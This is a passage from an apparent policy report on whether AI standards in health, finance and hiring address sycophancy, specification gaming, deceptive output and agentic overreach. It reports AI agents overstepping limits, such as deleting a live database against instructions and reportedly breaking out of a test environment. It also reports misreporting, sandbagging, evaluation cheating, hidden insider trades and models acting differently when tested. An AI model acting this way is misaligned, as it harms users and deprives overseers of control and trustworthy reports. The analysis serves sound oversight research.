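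| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread between models matters more to a hospital or bank than any single figure. Two products that do the same job could differ more than 70-fold in how often their underlying models cheat, and a demonstration might not reveal the difference. Buyers may also favor smaller models for their price and speed. A model from Google's Flash line, which the company sells as fast and cheap, had the worst result in the table, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

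An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model might be safe for a bank that never gives it similar tasks to those two, while the second would be a small risk in every department. A buyer would need the results for each scenario, and preferably for a few scenarios drawn from its own work.

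Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar in its capability evaluations, although these are designed to measure what a model can do. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of them. Some of the evaluations set models a computer security task, such as finding a hidden string in a simulated system by a defined route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or did things that the rules explicitly prohibited.

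AISI points out that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which matters to any organisation that tests a tool before buying it. Suppose a bank gives an agent 50 past loan files and asks it to find the errors, and the folder also contains the auditors' corrections. An agent that reads the corrections will get a perfect score, and the bank will learn nothing about how it handles a new file. A failure the bank hadn't considered would make its accuracy test misleading.

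The best controlled evidence on overreach itself still comes from software. Qu and colleagues found that, in coding tasks, Claude Code overstepped only when the prompt didn't state its limits. The effect would probably go in the same direction in a hospital, but its size may not be the same, because an agent there has different tools and a wrong action may be harder to undo.

### Incidents in use

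There is more evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is much less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects reports from people who say that an AI agent misbehaved while working for them. It had published 3,607 incidents by December 2026. An AI classifier sorted them into categories, and one incident can fall into several.

| Category | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
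|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 87 | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 45 | 1.2% |

The project describes its entries as reports, not verified events. It draws the published ones from GitHub, where programmers record software problems, and from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Nurses and recruiters seldom post on any of these sites. The project also doesn't sort incidents by sector and has no count of the tasks agents completed without trouble, so its data can't give a failure rate for medicine, finance or hiring.

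They are still useful for showing what people notice. Overeager agents appear most often because a user who finds a deleted folder or an email she didn't send knows that something has gone wrong. Sycophancy is probably undercounted, because a person whose assistant has agreed with her has little reason to complain and may never find out that the assistant was wrong. The same is true of successful deception. A hospital's incident database would also have this problem, since its entries would depend on what staff noticed.

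The classifier rated 78.8% of the reported incidents as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning the damage was critical or irreversible. Much of the work involved code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. A payment to the wrong account or a missed scan may be harder to reverse, so the same behaviour could cause severe harm more often in a bank or a clinic.

A well-known incident from July 2025 shows how several of these failures can occur together. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. The deletion was clearly overreach. The false statement is harder to classify because the agent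 could have been either mistaken or deceptive, and one incident isn't enough to tell which.

InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security evaluation. The agents went far beyond their authority to game a test that Hugging Face had no part in.

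The health algorithm that Obermeyer's team examined differs from all of these, because a hospital used it as intended and nobody had reported a problem. The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate record of how ill the patients were. Users were unlikely to report it, because a doctor who saw one patient's low score could not have known that it reflected what the health system usually spends.

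## Would the controls these standards already require catch the failures they do not name?

The controls these standards already require would catch only some of the failures they do not name. General controls can stop or reveal much agentic overreach and some deceptive outputs. They mostly miss sycophancy, and they catch specification gaming only when someone measures the result separately from the score. The table combines the codes from the three sectors. The finance row is based on FINRA and the FSB, and the employment row covers the seven documents on hiring and worker management.

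| Sector | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
| Finance | Covered indirectly | Named | Covered indirectly | Named |
| Employment | Covered indirectly in 6, absent in 1 | Covered indirectly in 6, absent in 1 | Covered indirectly in 4, absent in 3 | Covered indirectly in 3, absent in 4 |

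*Covered indirectly*, the most common code, shows only that a document calls for a control. Whether the control would detect the failure depends on what it measures. The code does suggest the best defence of the omissions, which is that a control can catch a failure the document doesn't name. A hospital that tests and monitors its tools, has people check their output and restricts what the tools can access may not need a list of the ways a model can fail.

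### Accuracy validation before use

An organisation validates a tool by running it on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) both suggest such tests.

Local validation is a valuable control because it would have exposed the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, reports that about 88% of the tool's alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge how well the tool performed overall.

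Sycophancy escapes this kind of test because the test questions normally leave out the user's opinion. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 95% of neutral questions correctly. In use, 30% of questions carry the user's wrong view, and the model gives way in 40% of the cases it would otherwise get right. Out of 1,000 questions:

- 700 are neutral, and the model gets 665 of them right.
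- 300 carry a wrong view. The model would have got 285 of them right, but it gives way in 114 and gets only 171 right.

That makes 836 right answers, so accuracy in use is about 84%. The validation figure stays at 95% because the validation questions haven't changed. Wrong answers have more than tripled, from 50 to 164, and 114 of them repeat what the user already thought.

More generally, accuracy in use is *a* × (1 − *s* × *g*), where *a* is accuracy on neutral questions, *s* is the share of questions that contain a wrong view, and *g* is the rate at which the model gives way to that view. A vendor can measure *g* in a laboratory but not *s*, which depends on how each hospital's or bank's staff write their questions.

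The example leaves out users who are right. If users stated a correct view on another 300 questions and the model deferred at the same rate, it would correct only about six of its own errors (300 × 5% × 40%). Deferring could spoil many more answers than it could fix, because an accurate model is usually right already.

Validation can catch specification gaming if the known answers reflect the real goal. A hospital that checked the algorithm for selecting patients for extra care against cost records would have passed it. As Sánchez points out, users could not see which target the developer had chosen, so a hospital would have had to ask what the score was supposed to predict before it could choose the right records.

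Deceptive outputs are harder to provoke in a test, because the test must create a situation in which the model might misreport its work, such as giving it a file that won't open. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, describes a related weakness in tests that check only outputs. A model summarising a long credit file may overlook a breached loan condition in the middle and still produce a fluent, confident summary. The submission proposes testing whether the model has taken in everything it received. A bank could do this by planting a breach on page 40 of a test file. This would catch both an oversight and a false claim to have read the whole file, but wouldn't distinguish between them.

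An accuracy test shows almost nothing about agentic overreach, because a system that only answers questions has no opportunity to overstep. Even a realistic trial run has limits, because models have behaved differently when they detected an evaluation, according to research cited by AI Standards Lab. The Lab recommends that firms introduce agents gradually and rely mainly on transaction caps, a restricted scope and automatic cut-offs, with testing beforehand as a supplement.

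### Monitoring for drift

Monitoring for drift would catch an update that made a model more agreeable if the hospital measured accuracy on real questions. If the rate at which the model in the example gave way rose from 40% to 60%, its accuracy in use would fall from 84% to 78%. A hospital that only reran its original test set every month would still measure 95%.

A tool that was sycophantic from the start would show a steady 84%. Comparing that figure with the validation result would reveal an 11-point gap, but the hospital would have more familiar explanations to try first, such as sicker patients or messier records.

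Specification gaming may improve the monitored figure. If a brokerage's complaints agent learns to close cases without resolving them, the number of closed cases jumps. An alarm set for falling performance would not go off, so the firm would also need someone to investigate unexplained improvements. False reports cause a similar problem if the monitored figure comes from the agent's own account of its work.

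The FSB's June draft proposed broader monitoring of agents. The FSB expects firms to need AI systems that alert people when an agent's behaviour departs from defined parameters, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. This could catch overreach if the parameters specify both what the agent may do and how well it should perform. The monitoring system is also a model, so a firm would need to test whether it too readily accepts the agent's explanation for an odd action.

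### Human review

Reviewers can work well with AI when its output is easy to check. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. When a system flags part of an image, a radiologist can check it by looking at that part again.

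A diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently couldn't reliably tell when to accept its advice, although the trial didn't test why access to it helped so little.

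People do much worse when the AI is wrong. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

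These figures don't estimate how often radiologists miss errors at work. The researchers made up the suggestions, the error rate was far higher than a real product's, and no patient depended on the answer. A smaller study found the same weakness when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Ten British screening readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI system that had missed them.

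None of these studies tested sycophancy, since the wrong suggestions didn't depend on what the reader thought. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors that repeat their own view. If users in the invented example caught 60% of the model's ordinary errors but only 10% of the ones that repeat their view, they would catch 30 of the 50 ordinary errors and about 11 of the other 114, or 25% overall. A hospital that had tested them only on neutral questions would expect them to catch 60%.

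Reviewers' skills may also decline. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

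The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the fall in detection to AI alone. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

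A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The figure for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

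The two results do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors performed their later unassisted procedures while their centres were routinely using AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The studies also counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced Norwegians performed no more than 25 procedures in the final phase. Still, the margin of error for the experienced Norwegians leaves little room for a loss as large as the Polish one. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that every reviewer gets worse. AI Standards Lab suggests that financial firms periodically test how well their staff do the work without AI, which would be useful whichever result is more typical.

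Human review can miss the other failures for different reasons. A supervisor who reads closed complaints one at a time may not see a pattern of gaming, and someone who approves a trade may be relying on the agent's false explanation of it.

Requiring approval before an action is a good defence against overreach, but The Asian Banker reports that the FSB accepted in its draft that people can't review every step an agent takes. The FSB recommended that people set an agent's limits and reserve individual approval, or sign-off by two people, for payments above a certain value. A person would then see a large payment but not a small one that the agent had no authority to make.

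### Access limits and logs

Access limits are the most useful of these controls against agentic overreach, because they can prevent an action without anyone having to notice it. Among the effective practices it has seen at firms, FINRA includes least privilege (giving each account only the access its work requires) for "human and non-human accounts". A brokerage agent with read-only access can't place a trade, even if it interprets a request to draft a rebalancing proposal as permission to trade.

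According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's draft went further and recommended least privilege for agents and any sub-agents, permissions that change in real time with an agent's behaviour, and a record of every transaction. The access controls in the hospital guidance are meant for employees, contractors and vendors, so a hospital would have to extend them to its agents on its own initiative.

Permissions are often too coarse to separate an authorised action from an unauthorised one. A clinic's scheduling agent needs to cancel appointments when patients ask to move them. Unless the software restricts it to the appointments of the patient who asked, it can also cancel someone else's to make room. This will appear in the log as an ordinary cancellation, and only a person who compares it with the original request will notice the error.

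Logs also help catch deceptive outputs that misstate what an agent did, but they help less when the agent misstates its reasons. In the simulated insider trade, a log could show that the agent read the tip before it bought the shares, but not that it bought them because of the tip.

Access limits can block some specification gaming. A lender's agent that can't edit due dates can't change them to make overdue loans look current. But access limits don't prevent sycophancy, since a model needs no special access to agree with someone. Stored prompts could help detect it. A brokerage that followed FINRA's suggestion to keep them could take 100 real questions containing a broker's opinion, delete the opinion, run them again and compare the answers. It could also count how many prompts contained a wrong opinion, which would give it the missing *s* in the accuracy formula.

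### Training people or testing the system

Warnings about overreliance usually lead to controls aimed at people, such as staff training. A control on the system would test whether the model's answer changes when the doctor's opinion does. Training might help staff catch more of the 164 wrong answers in the invented example, but the model would still produce all of them.

In a trial Sánchez describes, a 20-hour course in AI literacy was not enough to protect doctors from errors in a language model's advice. All 44 doctors had completed the course. Some received unaltered advice from the model, and others received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

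Some good advice about overreliance could make sycophancy worse. Sánchez favours having clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system. This gives a doctor something to compare the answer with, but she may then type her hypothesis into the question. She would do better to leave it out of the prompt. If staff did this often enough to cut the share of questions that contain a wrong view from 30% to 10%, accuracy in the example would rise from 84% to 91%. However, referral letters and clinical notes often state a suspected diagnosis, so a tool that reads them may pick up the opinion anyway.

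Sánchez also proposes studying how often clinicians disagree with a system as a possible sign of safety. A low rate could falsely reassure a hospital, because a sycophantic tool would rarely disagree with anyone.

### What a testable clause on sycophancy would contain

A testable clause would specify a comparison that someone can run and a result that someone can fail. One version might read:

> Before using a conversational AI tool to advise on decisions about patients, clients or job applicants, and after any change to its model or standing instructions, an organisation shall run a paired test or obtain one from the vendor. The test shall use at least 200 questions typical of the tool's work, with answers that qualified staff have agreed in advance. The tester shall ask each question three times, with no opinion, with a wrong opinion and with a correct opinion, and shall change nothing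 else in the question. The tester shall report how often a wrong opinion turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often the tool rejected a correct opinion. The organisation shall set a limit for each rate before the test, and shall not use the tool for this purpose if either rate exceeds its limit.

The first rate follows the stricter definition of sycophancy, so it leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The second rate discourages developers from making a tool stubborn. The retraining in the drug-name experiment had this side effect to some extent.

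The number of questions determines how precise the result is. If a model answers 190 of the 200 neutral questions correctly and gives way in 40% of those, its true rate probably lies between 33% and 47%, which is precise enough to reject the tool. A model that never gives way in 190 questions could still have a true rate of up to about 1.6%, which might matter in a hospital that asks it thousands of questions a week.

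### The case against such a clause

The most obvious objection is the staff time the test requires. Generating 600 answers takes little effort, but someone has to write wrong opinions that a competent colleague might hold. At ten minutes a question, 200 questions would take a clinician about 33 hours, which is a lot for a 50-bed hospital. The clause therefore lets an organisation obtain the test from the vendor, which could write one test for all its customers. A hospital that relied on the vendor would still need to check that the questions resembled its own work.

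A specific clause may also become outdated quickly. The FSB's advice on "synthetic employees" lasted only four months. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, and a general duty to supervise still applies when firms change their tools. The paired comparison should last longer than most technical details, since it works with any system that takes a question in words. The numbers and the types of question are more likely to need revision, and a standards body could put them in an annex updated every year.

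Box-ticking is the most serious problem. Developers who know the test can train a model to ignore sentences such as "I think it's reflux" but still defer to a diagnosis in a referral letter. The model would then pass the sycophancy test by specification gaming. A pass might also reassure doctors and make them check less. Testers could keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and present the opinion in different ways, including through a user who insists over several messages. This would make the test more expensive and its results harder to compare from year to year.

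These objections are good reasons not to require the test for every tool. A program that transcribes meetings or sorts applications by date doesn't need it. The case for requiring it is stronger for an assistant that advises doctors, brokers or recruiters, because its users will often have an opinion before they ask, and an ordinary accuracy test won't show how the assistant responds when they share it.

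## Do general AI standards name the failures that sector standards leave out?

General AI standards name some of the failures, mostly in documents that a hospital or an employer has little reason to read. NIST described specification gaming and deceptive outputs in a 2024 draft on generative AI, then left them out of the final version's list of risks. Federal guidance from October 2026 describes agentic overreach more fully than any sector standard does, but it is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. None of the general lists has an entry for sycophancy.

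### The NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Because these are qualities to aim for, failures appear only as the lack of one. For example, a sycophantic model is less reliable than it should be, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

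Two of the framework's detailed recommendations come closer to naming these failures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces both. One is to check whether a system achieves its "intended purposes and stated objectives". An organisation that checked the purposes and the objectives separately would catch specification gaming. The other is to have ways to switch off a system whose results are "inconsistent with intended use", which would help with an agent that oversteps. All four failures are *covered indirectly*.

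The main international standards are just as general. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, impact assessments and regular review. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's ordinary risk management process to AI. Both list sources of risk, such as the level of automation and a lack of transparency. The level of automation doesn't show whether a system exceeds its authority, and neither does the independence scale in the FDA's discussion paper. Here too the four failures are *covered indirectly*.

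### What NIST removed from its generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to one technology or setting. In April 2024, NIST published a draft profile for generative AI that listed 12 risks. Under one of them, "Human-AI Configuration", NIST warned that developers or users could accidentally mis-specify a system's goals or rewards, so that the model would not operate as intended. It also listed "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors" that result from a system's programming or from "anticipated human validation". The second phrase fits the recruiter's assistant that claims to have read all 200 applications, since that claim is geared toward human approval. The draft names both specification gaming and deceptive outputs. It also cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques failed to correct the deception.

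The final profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), followed in July. It kept the heading but cut the definition to five things: treating a system as human, needless aversion to it, automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. All five describe how a person responds to the system, not what the system does.

NIST also changed its definition of confabulation, its word for hallucination. The draft described a model as producing false content "to meet the programmed objective" of fulfilling a prompt, but the final version doesn't mention an objective. NIST still warns that a model may give false reasoning or citations that lead people to trust a wrong answer, which is close to a deceptive output. But it attributes the false content to statistical prediction and doesn't connect it with any goal of the model. The final profile's definitions name none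 of the four failures.

Between the two versions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked NIST to give misalignment more prominence. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), dated June 1, proposed a separate category for misalignment, arguing that it needs its own measurements and precautions and can arise without any human interaction. Human-AI Configuration would have kept aversion, over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. NIST's final definition of Human-AI Configuration matches these four items almost exactly, but NIST never created the separate category, and it removed the passages MIRI wanted to make more prominent. The match doesn't prove that NIST was acting on MIRI's comment, because other people may have suggested the same split.

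NIST gives no specific reason for the cut, but it says the profile focuses on risks with an existing evidence base and excludes "speculative risks" of more advanced systems. That rule is reasonable for a document that thousands of ordinary organisations might use, but it is a weak reason to drop these two failures. Obermeyer's team had documented the health algorithm in 2019, and GPT-4 had hidden its insider trades in 2023. A defender of the cut could fairly reply that the first is a borderline case and the second a simulation. That reply would have been reasonable in 2024, but tests published since then have made it much harder to defend. NIST left room for future updates to add risks, and it is now revising the 2023 framework.

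### Which categories reach the sector lists

The Joint Commission and CHAI reviewed the NIST framework when they wrote their hospital guidance. Most of the guidance's headings, such as those on privacy, data security and bias, correspond to one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. Explainability is the only characteristic without a heading. This overlap doesn't prove that the guidance borrowed from NIST, because hospitals worried about privacy and safety long before the framework was published in 2023.

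The generative AI profile seems to have had less influence. Overreliance appears in both the profile and the hospital guidance. Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, is second on the profile's list of risks, and NIST illustrates it with a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The hospital guidance, published 14 months later, never mentions it. If the guidance left out a risk that NIST had illustrated with a medical example, there is little reason to assume it would have included reward hacking if NIST had kept it in the profile.

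The finance framework of February 2026 is more directly connected to NIST's. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it "adapts" the NIST framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial firms. Josh Magri, who heads the Cyber Risk Institute, says in the same release that it aligns closely with NIST's standards. A framework adapted from NIST's starts with the same gaps as well as the same categories. Its developers could still fill those gaps, and a convenient place would be the AI Lexicon published with it, which is meant to give firms common definitions of AI capabilities and risks.

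FINRA shows that a sector body doesn't have to wait for NIST. It warned brokers in 2025 about badly designed reward functions and agents that exceed their authority, neither of which is among the final profile's 12 risks. The general standards therefore explain at most part of why the sector lists leave failures out.

### Newer guidance on agents

In January 2026, NIST used alignment researchers' own term, "specification gaming", in a request for information on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). It was asking about actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This is a useful addition to a field that mostly studies attackers, but it covers only failures that affect security. A complaints agent that closes cases without resolving them harms customers without affecting the brokerage's security. The request also seeks comments and makes no recommendations.

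The clearest account of overreach came in October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NSA and CISA are the federal signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and "super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent:

- takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, whether its operator or an attacker;
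- and thereby compromises explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or keep people in control.

This definition excludes prompt injection, which Qu and colleagues also exclude, and it includes limits that the operator never wrote down. The agencies' examples go beyond computer security to unauthorised messages and financial transactions. The scheduling agent that told two candidates their job was no longer available would fit the definition if someone considered its action significant. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require and stating the scope of each task in the instructions. In Qu and colleagues' tests, stating the scope was enough to stop Claude Code from overstepping.

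These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents over long tasks, although the agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A clinic manager who uses a scheduling agent is unlikely to consult them.

NIST's other recent work on agents is also about security. NIST is planning sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A draft from NIST (2026), open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks on agents. Overreach fits naturally under security, because an agent that deletes another team's file damages information much as an intruder would. Sycophancy fits poorly, because when an AI gives a doctor the answer she was hoping for, no breach has occurred and every system has worked as its security staff intended.

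AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, goes further than the federal guidance by specifying a test. In comments to the FSB, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) explains how the standard's controls would apply to an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The firm using the agent specifies which tools it may use, limits the size or rate of transactions, and records each tool use. The firm can also require human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. FINRA names overreach but does not suggest a test for it. The AIUC-1 test, like the insurer's test in the FSB's report, would be more informative if it also included ordinary tasks.

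### Documents for developers of the most capable models

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code names deceptive outputs, because it mentions deception as one way people could lose control of a model, and developers are expected to guard against models that deceive their evaluators.

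Loss of control is much more serious than agentic overreach. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The clinic's scheduling agent cancelled the wrong appointment even though the clinic could shut it down at any moment. The code also refers to models that depart from what people intend, which is broad enough to include specification gaming but doesn't describe a model that scores well on a bad measure. Agentic overreach and specification gaming are therefore both *covered indirectly*.

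The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues builds on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 and is mainly for developers. The severe risks it lists include a model's capability to manipulate or deceive people and the loss of understanding and control. It also covers sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. Sandbagging is a deceptive output if the false result helps the model avoid restrictions. The profile recommends that developers track mis-specified objectives even if they can't yet measure them. This is sensible, because a list limited to measurable risks would leave out most new ones.

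Barrett and colleagues left agentic systems to future versions of the profile, so overreach is coded as only *covered indirectly*. Sycophancy gets the same code because the profile calls for adversarial testing in general. The code for sycophancy is provisional, since the guidance on manipulation and deception would be a natural place to discuss sycophancy.

The table counts recommended controls as required. The codes for the NIST profile are based on its risk definitions. The AIUC-1 row covers only the controls on agents' use of tools.

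| Document | Main audience | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Any organisation | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
| NIST generative AI profile, draft | Any organisation | Covered indirectly | Named | Named | Covered indirectly |
| NIST generative AI profile, final | Any organisation | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
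| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Any organisation | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers and evaluators of agents | Absent | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Named |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Named | Covered indirectly |
| Berkeley profile | Developers | Covered indirectly | Named | Named | Covered indirectly |
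| AIUC-1, tool controls | Firms that build or use agents | Absent | Covered indirectly | Covered indirectly | Named |

### Do these failures belong with developers?

The pattern in the table suggests a defence of the sector standards' focus on privacy, local accuracy and staff training. Sycophancy, reward hacking and deception come largely from how a developer trains a model, and a hospital or employer can't retrain it. A 50-bed hospital with a duty to prevent these failures would spend time and money without changing the model. One developer could run a test that thousands of customers would otherwise repeat.

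Barrett and colleagues say an organisation should take on a risk task if it has enough information or capability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. By that test, the developer should clearly handle a model's general tendency to please its users. Training can also work very well, as it did against covert actions by OpenAI's o3.

But by the same principle, deployers are responsible for some of the work. A hospital decides which systems its scheduling agent can log into, and the developer can't set those permissions from a distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles 5,000 requests a month and tries to overstep in 100 of them, or 2%. If it can edit any patient's appointments, all 100 attempts succeed. If the developer trained the model to try this in only 0.5% of requests, 25 would succeed. If the hospital instead restricted the original agent to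 the appointments of the patient who asked, and this blocked nine attempts in ten, 10 would succeed. With both changes, two or three would succeed each month.

AIUC similarly argues that testing the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is under control, because the deployment also includes instructions, data, tools, permissions and points of human approval. The same model might summarise policies for one insurer and pay claims for another, and only the second insurer would have to worry about unauthorised payments.

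Specification gaming can also originate with either the developer or the deployer. The developer is responsible for a flawed training reward, but the brokerage that tells its agent to maximise closed complaints chose that target itself, as did the lender that asked for fewer overdue loans. NIST's draft covered both cases by referring to goals that "developers or users" had mis-specified. When NIST removed the passage, deployers lost a general warning that applied directly to them.

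Sycophancy is the strongest example of a failure that developers are responsible for, but deployers have some influence over it too. A hospital can tell a tool that it may refuse requests, which made a large difference to some models in the drug-name experiment, and can ask doctors to leave their opinions out of the prompt. Deployers can't remove an agent's tendency to produce deceptive outputs, but they can keep an independent log of its work.

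Another problem with the defence is that it would also justify leaving out bias. An employer can't retrain a biased hiring tool it bought from a vendor, but New York still forbids using the tool without an audit. The Joint Commission and CHAI likewise tell hospitals to check for bias in tools they didn't build. Deployers who can't repair a tool can restrict it, supervise it or buy another, whether the problem is bias or sycophancy.

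The division of labour between general and sector standards also assumes that someone has assigned responsibility for each failure. The Berkeley profile expressly doesn't provide all the guidance that applications in particular sectors may need, and the hospital guidance expressly doesn't direct developers. Together they may not cover a failure that depends on both the model and its setting. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need clarification.

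### Can a deployer learn what the developer found?

A deployer can sometimes find a developer's results, but no route is dependable. The easiest is a system card, a public document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers use such documents to report risks to downstream developers and users. Developers may withhold details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. But a hospital can use a system card only if it knows which model and version are in the product it bought. The card also describes the model before the vendor added its own instructions and connected it to patient records, so a low rate of sycophancy on general questions might not hold for referral letters.

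Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its capabilities and limitations for companies that build products on it. A company that sells a high-risk product must give its customers instructions that cover known risks, although this duty doesn't yet apply. A finding about sycophancy would reach a hospital only if both companies considered it worth including. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice send fuller reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but they publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the large-scale risks that the chapter covers. A sycophantic assistant for doctors probably doesn't pose such a risk.

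American rules are patchier. Colorado's act will require developers of covered tools to tell employers about the known risks, once the state can enforce it. The confidential files that the FDA is considering would inform the agency but not hospitals.

Outside testing avoids some of these obstacles. Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for named models, so a bank that knows which model its vendor uses can look up the rate without asking anyone's permission. AIUC suggests that financial institutions bring in a qualified assessor to obtain or evaluate evidence they can't get themselves. AIUC has a commercial interest in this advice because it publishes a standard that assessors could use. The advice is still reasonable for a large bank, but a community clinic probably couldn't afford an assessor.

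The clinic therefore has to rely on the questions it asks before it signs a contract. If it asks only the hospital guidance's general question about risks, the vendor can truthfully reply with a page about accuracy in older patients. If it asks how often the tool changes a correct answer when a doctor disagrees, the vendor has to give a number or admit that it doesn't have one.

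## Who writes sector standards, and how does a risk get onto the list?

In health and finance, the organisations that will use a sector standard help write it, along with vendors, consultants or regulators. A city department wrote New York's hiring rules after taking public comments, and a committee with no public membership list is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. The records show fairly well who convened each group and which documents it started from, but almost never who proposed a particular risk or argued against it.

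### Six stages between a risk and a published standard

A risk can enter a standard, or drop out of it, at any of these stages:

- Invitation: who takes part.
- Question: what the participants are there to answer.
- Starting texts: which existing documents they work from.
- Drafting: who writes the words.
- Agreement: how the group settles disputes, whether by consensus, by vote or by an official's decision.
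- Comment: who can respond to a draft, and whether the drafters have to act on what they hear.

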